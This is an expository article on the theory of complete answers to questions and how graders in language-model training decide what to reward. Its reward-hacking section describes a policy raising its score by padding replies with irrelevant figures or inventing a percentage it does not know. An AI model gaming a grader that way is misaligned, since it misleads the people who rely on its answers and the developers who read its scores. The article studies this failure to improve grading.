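# What counts as a complete answer: yes/no, numeric, timeline and causal questions, and the rewards that train language models to answer them

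## Questions, answers and the rewards that train language models

Different questions call for different kinds of information. "Was there a quorum?" calls for a yes or a no, "How much did the roof cost?" for an amount, "When did the strike end?" for a date, and "Why did the bridge fall?" for a cause. A complete answer settles everything the question asks, at the level of detail the asker needs. Logicians, linguists and philosophers have studied for decades what makes an answer complete. This is now also a practical problem, because companies that build language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) train them partly by scoring their replies, and whoever designs the scoring has to decide, explicitly or by default, what counts as answering the question.

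Here are two possible replies to the question "How much did the company cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025?" Reply A is that the company installed 40 heat pumps, moved 3 depots to solar power and trained 1,200 staff. Reply B is that the company cut its emissions by 18%, from 50,000 to 41,000 tonnes. None of the numbers in Reply A is an amount of emissions, and the asker can't calculate one from them, even if they are all true. Reply A would be a good answer to "What did the company do about its emissions?", but here it has what one can call surface specificity, which is concrete detail that does little or nothing to answer the question. Reply B gives the amount, and its two tonnages let the asker check the percentage, since the cut of 9,000 tonnes is 18% of 50,000.

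### Sentences, questions, replies and answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* distinguishes between an interrogative sentence, the question it expresses, and the act of asking that question. One sentence can express two questions. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can ask whether Jones lives in any of the three countries, or which one he lives in. "Yes" completely answers the first question but is nearly useless to someone asking the second. Whether an answer is complete therefore depends on the question, and anyone who has only the sentence must first work out which question it expresses.

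The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, asked to get information, from exam questions, asked to get the hearer to display knowledge. A training prompt is an exam question when the developer already has the correct answer, but the people who later use the model mostly ask real questions. An examiner who knows that the figure is 18% can overlook vagueness in a reply that would leave a user without the figure they need.

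A reply is anything said in response to a question, including "I don't know", but an answer is narrower. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", and they did not require it to be true. "The company cut its emissions by 30%" is a direct but false answer to the emissions question. Reply A may be entirely true, but it contains no direct answer. "By more than a tenth" is a partial answer because it rules out some amounts without settling which is right. "Its emissions went up" is a corrective answer because it rejects the question's assumption that the company cut them. Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct ones, though if emissions did go up, no other reply would serve the asker better.

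The form of a reply doesn't reliably show any of this. Someone who answers a dinner invitation with "I'd rather just go to bed" has declined it without using the word "no". *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020) presents 34,268 question-answer pairs built around indirect answers like this one. Such an answer can settle the question without taking the expected form, whereas reply A looks like an answer to "how much?" but leaves the question unsettled.

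Theorists also disagree about what counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the question "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists accept the full sentence "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" as the correct answer and do not count the bare name. Pavel Tichý held that only the name is an answer. David Braun would accept "Someone over three inches tall was the President" as a correct answer, though, like reply A, it is true and on the subject but of no use to the asker. The encyclopedia concludes that "answer" is a technical term that each theory has to define. Anyone who scores answers by machine has to define it too.

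### From a reply to a training signal

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it is given and answers questions only by accident. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" In another of his examples, the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. The first three words were a complete answer, but the model had not learned to stop there. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

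Part of that further training consists of showing the model good question-and-answer pairs to imitate. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number for each attempt and adjusts itself so as to receive higher numbers. For a language model one round goes like this:

1. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, receives a question and produces several different replies to it.
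2. A grader, meaning anything that scores a reply, gives each one a number, the reward.
3. The learning algorithm changes the policy's internal settings so that high-scoring replies become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.

Developers repeat the round over many thousands of questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small open model write 16 replies to each medical or scientific question. They had a second model score the replies, then used the scores to update the first model.

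The algorithm raises the probability of a reply that scored above the average and lowers that of a reply that scored below it, so if all 16 replies earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. For the emissions question, training can teach a policy to prefer replies like B only if the policy sometimes produces one and the grader scores it above replies like A.

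The reward also usually covers the whole reply. If a reply gives the 18% and then discusses the heat pumps and the depots, the update makes all of it more likely, whichever part earned the score. Over many samples, training may remove the useless part, provided that shorter replies without it score at least as well, but they won't if the grader even slightly favors detail.

### Three kinds of grader

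The learned reward model is the oldest type of grader in wide use. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard method. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a model to give the chosen replies higher scores. The model then scores replies in place of people during reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write down what a complete answer is. The score can reflect whatever led people to prefer one reply to another, as well as features that merely tend to accompany good replies. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the artefacts that such models pick up, and Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough to people who evaluate them quickly.

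A cheaper option is to prompt an existing language model to act as judge. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of one machine judgement at less than a cent. The judgements then depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Under one influential prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge must choose the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the user's question better. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without favouring length. This list includes level of detail, which reply A has in abundance, but not completeness.

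A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often specific to one question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no checks. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its first item requires exactly five distinct artefacts, so the judge can check part of the answer's completeness by counting. Later items cover engaging language and consistent style.

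How well a rubric works depends on its criteria. If a rubric for the emissions question gave most of its weight to "states the amount by which emissions fell", reply B would pass and reply A would fail. If a less careful author instead wrote "includes specific figures", "describes concrete measures" and "keeps to the company's own operations", reply A would score higher without answering the question, because it meets all three criteria and reply B misses the one about measures.

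There is some evidence that training works better with criteria written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics of 7 to 20 items, which a language model wrote separately for each prompt, with a single list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for all prompts. Training on the generic list worked less well, which they attribute to its missing what each prompt required. Compared with using a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric, their best method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench itself scores by rubric, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics.

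The remaining kind of grader is a fixed rule that compares the reply with a reference answer. Lambert's example is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" A short program extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the grader can instead run the program on test cases. Rules can also give partial credit. OpenAI's guide to a grading feature that it is now withdrawing describes grades anywhere from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a fixed rule amounts to a rubric with a single criterion.

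A fixed rule with "18%" as its reference answer would pass reply B and fail reply A, and details about heat pumps would not change the result. But it might also fail "by 9,000 tonnes", which is a good answer, unless the rule had been written to allow for tonnes. Whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance which forms of answer to accept and how much error to allow. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that being able to check a reply against a known solution does not determine what to reward or by how much.

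### Reward hacking

All these graders produce scores that stand in for what developers want, which is a model that answers people's questions. Reward hacking happens when a policy raises the score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that, across the set of all policies that choose their actions with some probability, as language models do when they sample replies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant. A model can't learn from a constant reward because every reply gets the same score.

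The theorem shows that hacking is possible, not that any particular training run will end in it. For finite sets of policies, the same researchers prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why hacking still happens in practice. A grader reduces everything people care about in a reply to one number, so very different replies, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. Early in training, better scores tend to go with better replies. As training optimises harder for the score, the policy moves towards unusual replies that the grader judges inaccurately, and superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

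Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward has learned the scored task and may do it well on new questions too, but the scored task was the wrong one. Rubrics do not remove this problem. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training optimises the policy to pass the rubric under the judging procedure in use, and the aim behind the rubric affects training only through that procedure.

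In the emissions question, if the policy has no information about the company's emissions, finding the right amount is hard or impossible, but listing plausible measures with plausible numbers is easy. A grader that rewards figures will push the policy towards replies like A. A grader that rewards any percentage will push it towards inventing one, which has the right form for an answer to "how much?" but is worse than no answer if the asker believes it. Neither grader would reward the honest reply, "I don't know".

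Whether graders can do better depends partly on whether anyone can define a complete answer to each kind of question precisely enough for a machine to check. The theory of questions can help a good deal with those definitions, but we have to examine the models trained on them to find out whether they answer the question or only appear to.

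## What makes an answer complete

Suppose someone setting the table asks "Who is coming to dinner?" and is told "Paul is." That may be all they need to know if Paul is the only guest, but if Nina is coming too, they will put out too few chairs. A definition of completeness that a machine could apply has to distinguish these cases, and the leading definitions do so in different ways.

### From a list of answers to a partition

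Belnap and Steel require that a direct answer settle the question completely and add nothing. If the question is "Who is coming to dinner?", "Someone from work" doesn't settle it, and "Only Paul, and he's bringing wine" adds a detail that wasn't asked for. Some questions, such as "Is it Paul or Nina who is coming?", list their own candidates. "Who is coming to dinner?" lists none, so we still need a rule for finding its direct answers, and in particular for deciding whether "Paul is coming" still counts as one when Nina is coming too.

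In 1973 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a question presents a choice among propositions, which are what statements claim to be the case. For the dinner question, these are that Paul is coming, that Nina is coming, and so on for everyone who might come. In 1977 the linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed keeping only the true ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference is minor and the two theories share a weakness. Neither gives a criterion that explains why "Paul is coming" counts as a possible answer but "Only Paul and Nina are coming" does not.

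Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, raises a more technical objection. Anyone who learns Alice's phone number also learns whether it ends in 6, so a theory should show that the question about the number includes the question about its last digit. But the set of propositions of the form "Alice's number is such-and-such" shares no member with the pair "it ends in 6" and "it doesn't end in 6". A theorist can avoid this problem by checking that every answer in one set implies some answer in the other. Questions then need a special definition of inclusion that statements do not, which Ciardelli considers a serious shortcoming.

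Karttunen took the complete answer to be all the true propositions together. If Paul and Nina are coming, the complete answer to "Who is coming?" is "Paul is coming and Nina is coming". Linguists call such an answer weakly exhaustive. A strongly exhaustive answer adds that nobody else is coming. In their handbook chapter *Questions* (2011), the Amsterdam philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof show why the addition matters. In their example, Mary and Suzy are coming to dinner, but John believes that Mary, Suzy and Bill are. John believes both true propositions, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows who is coming.

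The same two philosophers had already made strong exhaustiveness part of what a question is. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, treat a question as a partition, a division of all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. Two ways the world might be belong to the same cell of the dinner question if the guest list is the same in both, however much they differ otherwise. With two possible guests there are four cells:

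| | Nina is coming | Nina is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| Paul is coming | Cell 1: both | Cell 2: only Paul |
| Paul is not coming | Cell 3: only Nina | Cell 4: nobody |

The line between the columns separates the two answers to the yes/no question of whether Nina is coming, and the line between the rows does the same for Paul. Each additional possible guest doubles the number of cells, so with ten possible guests there are 1,024 complete answers. We can describe any reply by the cells it leaves open.

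| Reply | Cells left open | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Only Paul" | 2 | Complete |
| "Paul, and perhaps others" | 1, 2 | Partial |
| "If Paul comes, Nina will too" | 1, 3, 4 | Partial |
| "Only Paul, and he's bringing wine" | Part of 2 | Over-informative |
| "The roast weighs 2.4 kg and went in at 17:40" | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Not an answer |

*The pragmatics of questions and answers* (Potts, 2007) uses the cells a reply leaves open as a rough measure of how far it answers the question. Details about the roast make no difference to this measure, however precise they are. Groenendijk and Stokhof add that when two replies leave the same cells open, the one with less extra information is better, so "Only Paul" is better than the version with the wine.

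Which cells a reply leaves open also depends on what the asker already believes. If the host knows that Nina can't come, only cells 2 and 4 are open before the reply, and "Paul is coming" is a complete answer. But if the host wrongly believes that Nina never goes anywhere without Paul, and only Nina is coming, the true reply "Nina is coming" will lead the host to conclude that both are. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that a false statement can also lead someone to believe the true answer, though that person doesn't then have knowledge of it.

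They also allow indirect answers. If the host asks whether Paul is coming, "He'll come if he finds a babysitter" leaves both yes and no possible. But the host can now ask whether Paul will find a babysitter, and someone else may be able to answer that.

### Resolving an issue, and fitting the question

Partitions don't suit every question. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples is "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" Its natural complete answers are "If Ann comes, Bill will" and "If Ann comes, Bill won't". On the standard logical reading of "if", both are true when Ann doesn't come, so they overlap and can't be cells of a partition. A simple partition also can't represent the difference between answering the question as intended and making it moot by saying "Ann isn't coming".

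Inquisitive semantics, a more recent framework, drops the requirement that answers must not overlap. On Ciardelli's account, we know what a question means when we know what information would resolve it, so its meaning is the set of all bodies of information that do. If some information resolves the question, any stronger information does too. The dinner question gets much the same analysis as before, because information resolves it exactly when it falls within one of the four cells. "Only Paul, and he's bringing wine" is stronger than "Only Paul", so it also resolves the question.

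The theories differ on questions for which several true answers would each be enough. "Sergey" and "Anastasia" both resolve "What is a common Russian name?", and neither is *the* complete answer. Ciardelli proves that a partition can represent a question only if, in every possible situation, there is a single true proposition that is both necessary and sufficient to establish in order to resolve the question truthfully.

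The linguist Manfred Krifka treats a question as a pair made up of a background and a restriction. In "Who is coming to dinner?", the background is what the question already supplies, "... is coming to dinner", and the restriction is the range of things that may fill the gap, in this case people, so "Paul" fits but "at eight" doesn't. The restriction is the theory's closest equivalent to the answer type that graders need, which is the form a complete answer must take.

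Krifka's pairs contain more information than sets of answers. If the list of possible guests is fixed, "Who is coming?" and "Who isn't coming?" have the same four cells, because anyone who can answer one can answer the other. But "Only Paul" picks out cell 2 as a reply to the first question and cell 3 as a reply to the second. The pairs distinguish these questions, and they also explain why "yes" doesn't answer "Is the door open or closed?" But they don't determine when a fitting reply is complete, since "Paul" fits "Who is coming?" whether or not Nina is coming.

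### Does the wording fix the complete answer?

If completeness depended only on a question's wording and the facts, a developer could write a grader without knowing who was asking or why. The argument that it does needs three premises:

1. The wording determines the possible answers, including whom or what they cover and how finely they distinguish.
2. In every situation, exactly one possible answer is true and complete.
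3. A reply is complete only if it gives that answer.

A question's wording may not determine its possible answers, because it can leave open the domain, the range of people or things the question covers. Karttunen objected that, under strong exhaustiveness, nobody could know who dates Mary without knowing something about people they had never heard of. The usual response is that context limits the domain. In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, van Rooy (2003) writes that someone who asks who will come to the concert wants a full list of those who will come from among the people they care about. This answers Karttunen's objection, but it relies on context to identify those people, since the word "who" does not.

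Potts uses the question "What cards do you have?" as an example. A dealer who notices that cards are missing needs to hear every card, while a player who has just folded and wants to know what beat him needs to hear only the good ones. Potts also draws on conversations from Pragbot, an online game whose players coordinated a search by instant message. In one game, they needed six consecutive hearts. When asked "Have you found anything?", one player replied "no, just 2H", meaning the two of hearts. The reply doesn't imply that the player had seen no diamonds.

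A question's wording often also leaves open the grain of the answer, which is how finely it distinguishes possibilities. Players in the game Pragbot couldn't see each other and kept asking versions of "Where are you?" A typical answer was "still at the right bottom corner". Nobody replied that they were in the Pragbot world, which would have been true but unhelpful. The answer "In Northampton", given at the start of a game, caused confusion because it answered a question about the real world. Grain differs from exhaustiveness here. A player is in only one place, so there is no list to complete, but the answer can name an area as large as a town or as small as a corner.

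A defender of the first premise could write the missing details into the question, as in "Which of the eight people I invited are coming to dinner tonight?" This is good practice for anyone writing test questions, but a defender who does it concedes that the original wording left something out. Most users of a language model also won't write their questions this way.

False presuppositions count against the claim that every situation contains a true and complete answer. For Belnap and Steel, a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. "What is Alice's phone number?" presupposes that Alice has a phone number. If she doesn't, every number is wrong, and the right reply corrects the presupposition by saying "She doesn't have a phone." The formal repair is easy, and Ciardelli suggests restricting the partition to situations in which the presupposition holds. In their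 handbook chapter, Groenendijk and Stokhof also consider a specially marked cell for situations in which it fails.

Someone still has to decide what the question presupposes, and theorists don't always agree. Some hold that a "who" question, such as "Who is coming to dinner?", presupposes that at least one person fits the description, and others don't. "Nobody is coming to dinner" is a corrective answer on the first view and a complete answer, cell 4 of the partition, on the second. A sensible grader would accept it on either view if it is true.

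Mention-some answers are a harder problem for the claim that there is only one complete answer. A mention-some answer gives one suitable instance when the asker doesn't need a full list. If a tourist in Amsterdam asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", either "At the Central Railway Station" or "At the Athenaeum bookstore" is enough. Groenendijk and Stokhof contrast the tourist with someone setting up a distribution network for foreign newspapers, who could ask the same question but would need to hear about every shop.

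The answer given to the tourist seems to be more than a partial answer that happens to be good enough. If it were only that, we would expect other partial answers to be good enough too, and they aren't. "Not at the Bijenkorf", an Amsterdam department store, rules out some possibilities but doesn't tell the tourist where to go. Van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, adds that "John knows where he can find an Italian newspaper" is normally true if John knows of one suitable place. Whether one instance is enough therefore seems to affect what the words mean, as well as how little a polite answerer can say.

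Wording sometimes shows whether an answer must cover every case or only some, though most questions contain no such sign. "Who, for example, came to the party?" asks for only some of the guests, while "Where you can get gas depends on what day it is" concerns all the places that sell gas.

One can still defend a fixed meaning by giving up the third premise. Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, keeps strongly exhaustive answers as the only proper ones but lets the asker's goals override them. He notes that questions asked purely for information, such as "Where do coral reefs grow?", seem to call for a full list. But when a traveller in Berlin who wants the next train to Potsdam asks where to buy a ticket, a passer-by might name one ticket shop, lead the traveller to it, hand over a ticket, or remark that there are no ticket inspectors on the trains today. Each successive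 response serves a higher-level goal in the traveller's plan and answers the question less directly. This defence keeps a standard meaning for the question but gives up the conclusion that a grader needed, because the wording no longer determines which reply would satisfy the asker.

### Completeness as settling a decision

Van Rooy (now spelled van Rooij) proposes that people ask questions because they face decisions, and that an answer is complete when it resolves the asker's decision. In his view, a question's wording only partly determines its meaning, and the decision determines the rest.

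A decision problem has three parts: the actions open to the asker, the probability *P*(*w*) that the asker gives to each situation *w*, and the utility *U*(*a*, *w*) of taking action *a* in that situation. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*)

After learning *C*, the asker drops the situations that *C* rules out, adjusts the other probabilities and calculates again. *C* resolves the decision if some action is now at least as good as every alternative in every situation that remains. Van Rooy measures the value of learning *C* by how much it improves the asker's prospects:

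UV(*C*) = (highest expected utility after learning *C*) − (highest expected utility now)

Suppose the tourist can walk to either the station or the palace. Benz gives the station a 2/3 probability of having Italian newspapers and the palace a 1/3 probability. We also assume that the two are independent, and that finding a newspaper is worth 1 and not finding one is worth 0. A tourist who has to choose now will go to the station, with an expected utility of 2/3. The table compares van Rooy's measure with an older one from statistics, which he used in some of his work and which counts only the gain from changing one's plan.

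| Reply | Best action afterwards | Gain from changing plan | Change in prospects (UV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At the station" | Station | 0 | 1/3 |
| "At the palace" | Palace | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "At both" | Either | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Not at the station" | Palace | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The older measure gives "At the station" no value because the tourist was going there anyway, which is hard to accept. Van Rooy's measure gives all three positive replies the same value. It has an odd result of its own, however. "Not at the station" lowers the tourist's prospects from 2/3 to 1/3, yet it resolves the decision, because going to the palace is now at least as good as going to the station whatever the facts are. So a reply can settle what to do and still have negative utility, because it is bad news. A grader that rewarded UV would penalise honest bad news even when it settled the matter. (If there were a third place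 to try, "Not at the station" would no longer settle anything.)

The same numbers show why one instance is enough for the tourist. The probability that at least one of the two places has a newspaper is 7/9. The tourist will find a newspaper whenever there is one, whether the answer lists every place that has them or names just one. Either answer raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 7/9, so each has an expected value of 1/9. Van Rooy breaks such ties in favour of the less informative answer, which takes less effort to process. The full list is worth more to the distributor, who has to make a decision about every shop.

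He treats domain and grain in the same way. The domain contains only the individuals who could affect the decision. Someone who asks "Where do you live?" to decide which city to visit needs to hear "Amsterdam", while someone sending a letter needs the full address. Preferences matter even to mention-some answers. If I ask where I can buy Stephen King's books, a shop at the other end of the country is a true answer but not a useful one.

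A response can resolve the decision behind a question without answering the question, as when a passer-by hands the tourist an Italian newspaper. Van Rooy suggests requiring that an answer also be about the question, but he sets such cases aside. A grader needs this requirement, because without it a score for completeness would become a score for general helpfulness.

### What the answerer knows

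Benz objects that van Rooy measures an answer only by the asker's expectations, which may be wrong. In his example, a tourist in Amsterdam wants an Italian newspaper, but a strike has disrupted deliveries of foreign newspapers. To put numbers on it, suppose the tourist gives the station a 50% chance of having Italian newspapers and the palace 45%, and would raise the palace to 90% on hearing that foreign newspapers had arrived there. The person the tourist asks knows that the palace received British newspapers but no Italian ones. "The palace got foreign newspapers today" is true and raises the tourist's estimated chance of success from 50% to 90%, but it sends the tourist to the palace, where there are no Italian newspapers.

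Benz therefore models asking and answering as a game between two people who want the same outcome, and he works backwards from the end:

1. For each reply that the answerer believes to be true, work out what the asker would do after hearing it.
2. Calculate the expected utility of that action, using the answerer's probabilities instead of the asker's.
3. Give the reply with the highest result.

The remark about foreign newspapers now scores 0 because the tourist would go to the palace. Saying nothing scores better because the tourist would go to the station, which may have a newspaper. "At the station", "At the palace" and "At both" each score 1 when the answerer knows them to be true. If the answerer knows only that the station has no newspaper, saying so is the best reply available, although van Rooy's measure gives it a negative value.

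This seems the better account of a good answer, but it is demanding, because the answerer needs some idea of the asker's beliefs as well as their aims. Benz imagines a reply that gives only the name of the man who delivered the newspapers that morning. It is the best possible reply if the asker can work out from the name which places have Italian newspapers, even though the answerer can't. He leaves open how to derive the utilities from the question and its background.

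Jonathan Ginzburg had earlier made completeness relative to the asker's goals and knowledge, without measuring utility. Van Rooy retells several examples from Ginzburg's two-part *Resolving questions* (1995). In one, a flight attendant asks Jill, who is about to step off a plane in Helsinki, whether she knows where she is. "Helsinki" shows that she does. If a taxi driver asks her the same question as she gets out of his cab in Helsinki, the same answer shows that she doesn't really know. In another, someone asks the director of an institute who has been attending its talks. "A number of linguists and psychologists" satisfies a visiting politician, but a researcher in the field needs to know which kinds of linguist and psychologist.

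The politician is a difficult case for van Rooy, because it isn't clear that any decision depends on the answer. Van Rooy can treat pure curiosity as the problem of finding out what the world is like, but a full answer to that would include every name, and the politician wanted much less. Ginzburg's account, which is based on goals, covers this case more naturally, but it gives no number for comparing two incomplete answers.

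### When the grader cannot see the purpose

If completeness depends on the asker's purpose, a grader that sees only a question and a reply lacks some of the information it needs to judge the reply. Suppose one reply names a single newspaper shop and another lists forty. The grader will prefer the single shop if it assumes the asker is a tourist, and the list if it assumes a distributor. If graders' assumptions vary from one question to the next, part of the reward is noise. If they always make the same assumption, training will fit the policy to one kind of asker, and the policy will serve others badly.

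We also risk losing the ability to talk about a question apart from any particular asker, a concern van Rooy takes from Ginzburg and the linguist Ivan Sag. We need this ability to explain, for instance, how several people can share a question, and anyone who compares models on a common set of questions relies on it. Van Rooy's solution is to treat the meaning of an interrogative sentence as a rule that yields a set of complete answers once someone supplies the purpose. The models then share a question, but the examiner has to supply the purpose.

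A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 shows how much a grader can judge without knowing the purpose of a question. As van Rooy applies it, one question is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when each complete answer to the first implies a complete answer to the second. A true, full list of shops is therefore at least as useful as the name of one shop on it, if reading takes no effort. But reading does take effort, and a grader that ignores this will push a policy towards ever longer answers.

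The theorem also shows where this default doesn't apply. Neither a full list of shops without opening hours nor a single shop with its opening hours implies the other. When two questions are related in this way, each is more useful than the other for some decision, so no ranking holds for every purpose. The default also doesn't favour an answer just because it looks specific, since figures like those in reply A to the emissions question don't imply a complete answer, however many there are.

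The dispute between van Rooy and Benz bears on who should grade answers. People who compare replies they can't check can report how much better informed they feel, which is close to van Rooy's measure and open to the same objection. A grader that has the facts, for example from a reference answer, is in the position of Benz's answerer. It can work out what the asker would conclude from the reply and check whether that conclusion is true.

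### A checklist for question writers

Whoever writes a question for training or testing can supply most of what the wording leaves out by settling five things:

- **Possible answers.** What form must an answer take, and which answers are in the running?
- **Exhaustiveness.** Does the asker need a full list, including the information that there is nothing else on it, or will one suitable instance do?
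- **Grain.** How finely must the answer distinguish?
- **Purpose.** What does the asker want the answer for?
- **Presuppositions.** What does the question take for granted, and which corrective answer should pass if that is false?

The purpose of a question often determines how exhaustive and how fine-grained the answer must be. A homeowner making an insurance claim needs the cost of a roof to the penny, while a neighbour wondering whether to replace theirs needs it only to the nearest thousand. The table applies the checklist to four questions, with one plausible purpose for each.

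| | "Was there a quorum?" | "How much did the roof cost?" | "When did the strike end?" | "Why did the bridge fall?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Yes or no | Amounts of money | Dates | Causes of the fall |
| Exhaustiveness | Either answer settles it | The whole cost, including labour | The date on which the last strikers returned | Every cause that an engineer could have removed |
| Grain | No head count needed | To the penny | To the day | Down to the part that failed |
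| Purpose | To decide whether a vote was valid | To claim on insurance | To work out lost wages | To prevent another collapse |
| Presupposition | The meeting took place | The roof had a cost | The strike has ended | The bridge fell |

Sometimes a question writer can't settle on one purpose because real users will ask the same question for different reasons. The writer can then list the likely purposes and accept a reply that meets any of them. The writer can also reward a reply that states which purpose it assumes, so that a user with a different purpose knows to ask again.

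## Yes/no questions

"Was there a quorum?" divides the possibilities into two cells, one in which there was a quorum and one in which there wasn't. No question has a simpler partition, and most of the checklist is met automatically because there is no list to complete and no level of detail to choose. The presupposition that the meeting took place still needs checking, since "The meeting didn't take place" corrects the question instead of answering it.

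A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a reply that rules one out establishes the other. Partial and complete answers therefore coincide, as Agha and Warstadt (2020) point out. Requiring a relevant reply to rule out an answer would exclude replies such as "The chair was still counting heads when I left", which are relevant but don't settle the question. Such replies make yes/no questions harder to grade than to specify.

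### The same cells in a different form

"Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" have the same two cells, but only the first takes "yes". Krifka's theory explains this by what each question leaves to be filled in. Linguists still disagree about how many answers a plain yes/no question presents. Some say "Is the door open?" presents two, that the door is open and that it isn't. Others say it presents only the first, which "yes" affirms and "no" rejects. Matthewson (2024), in *Three types of polar questions, and an answer to the monopolar/bipolar debate*, lists supporters of both views and of a third, on which yes/no questions can be of either kind. She lists Krifka's papers under two of the three views and reports no consensus.

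A grader doesn't have to settle this debate, but it does have to match "yes" and "no" to the right cells. "Is the door closed?" has the same cells as "Is the door open?", but "yes" picks out the other one. If a developer rewords a question several ways and keeps "yes" as the reference answer for all of them, a fixed rule will mark some true replies wrong. It is safer to store the full statement, "The door is open", and list the short forms that express it for each wording. The grader should then reject a reply for its form only when the form leaves the content unclear, so it should accept "Open" as an answer to "Is the door open?"

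### Requests in the form of yes/no questions

"Can you tell me how much the roof cost?" is a yes/no question in form, but the asker wants an amount. One test is whether the asker would have to ask again after a bare "yes". They usually wouldn't after "Can you swim?", but they would after the question about the roof, so its answer type should come from the question inside the request, "How much did the roof cost?" A bare "no" is still useful, because the asker then knows to try someone else.

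"Do you know if there was a quorum?" contains a second yes/no question, so "yes" could mean either that the answerer knows or that there was a quorum. "Could you shorten this letter?" is a request for a shorter letter, so no statement is a complete answer to it.

### Answers that only point one way

A judge can easily translate an indirect refusal such as "I'd rather just go to bed" into "no". A reply that only makes one answer more likely is harder to grade. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) gives three replies of increasing strength to "Will the wedding be outside?": "It's cloudy", "Forecast said rain was likely" and "It already started to rain". Even the last is logically compatible with an outdoor wedding, so a strict grader that accepts only replies that entail yes or no would treat all three as non-answers.

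To find out how people judge such replies, they recruited 279 participants and analysed responses from the 220 who passed their checks. In one of the 12 scenarios, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. The accomplice might reply that the whole family is inside, that there were voices, that there's a light on, or that the house has two entrances. Participants estimated the probability of "yes" before and after reading the reply, said how committed they were to each estimate, and rated the reply's relevance. They rated replies as more relevant when the evidence was stronger.

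The best single predictor of the ratings was a measure based on the Bayes factor, the number by which a reply multiplies the odds of "yes". If *p* is the probability of "yes" before the reply and *q* the probability after it, then:

Bayes factor = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A reply that raises the probability from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4. One that raises it from 90% to about 97% also multiplies them by 4, from 9 to 36. Measuring the change in the asker's overall uncertainty predicted the ratings less well. It also gives a score of zero to a reply that moves the asker from 20% to 80%, because they are as uncertain as before, even though the reply reversed their opinion.

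The Bayes factor suits a grader because in principle it measures the strength of the evidence independently of the asker's prior beliefs, which the grader rarely knows. It doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. A light in the window may be enough evidence that someone is home for a neighbour deciding whether to ring the bell, but a burglar would want more. People also judge relevance by more than belief change. Some participants in the study rated a reply as relevant when it hadn't changed their own estimate, perhaps because they were thinking of what another listener would learn.

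### When "no" is complete but unhelpful

Suppose a customer asks "Do you have iced tea?" and the bartender has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" answers the question, but most people would say more. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), 162 people answered questions like this in 30 short scenarios. Their most common kind of reply offered only the closest substitute, here the iced coffee.

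A second experiment, with 130 recruits, tested whether people were simply naming the most similar item. Each of its 12 scenarios came in two versions, with the same items available but a different purpose behind the question. People changed what they offered to fit the purpose. The researchers also gave the scenarios to several language models, including GPT-3, with these results in the second experiment:

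| Reply | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, one example of a good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
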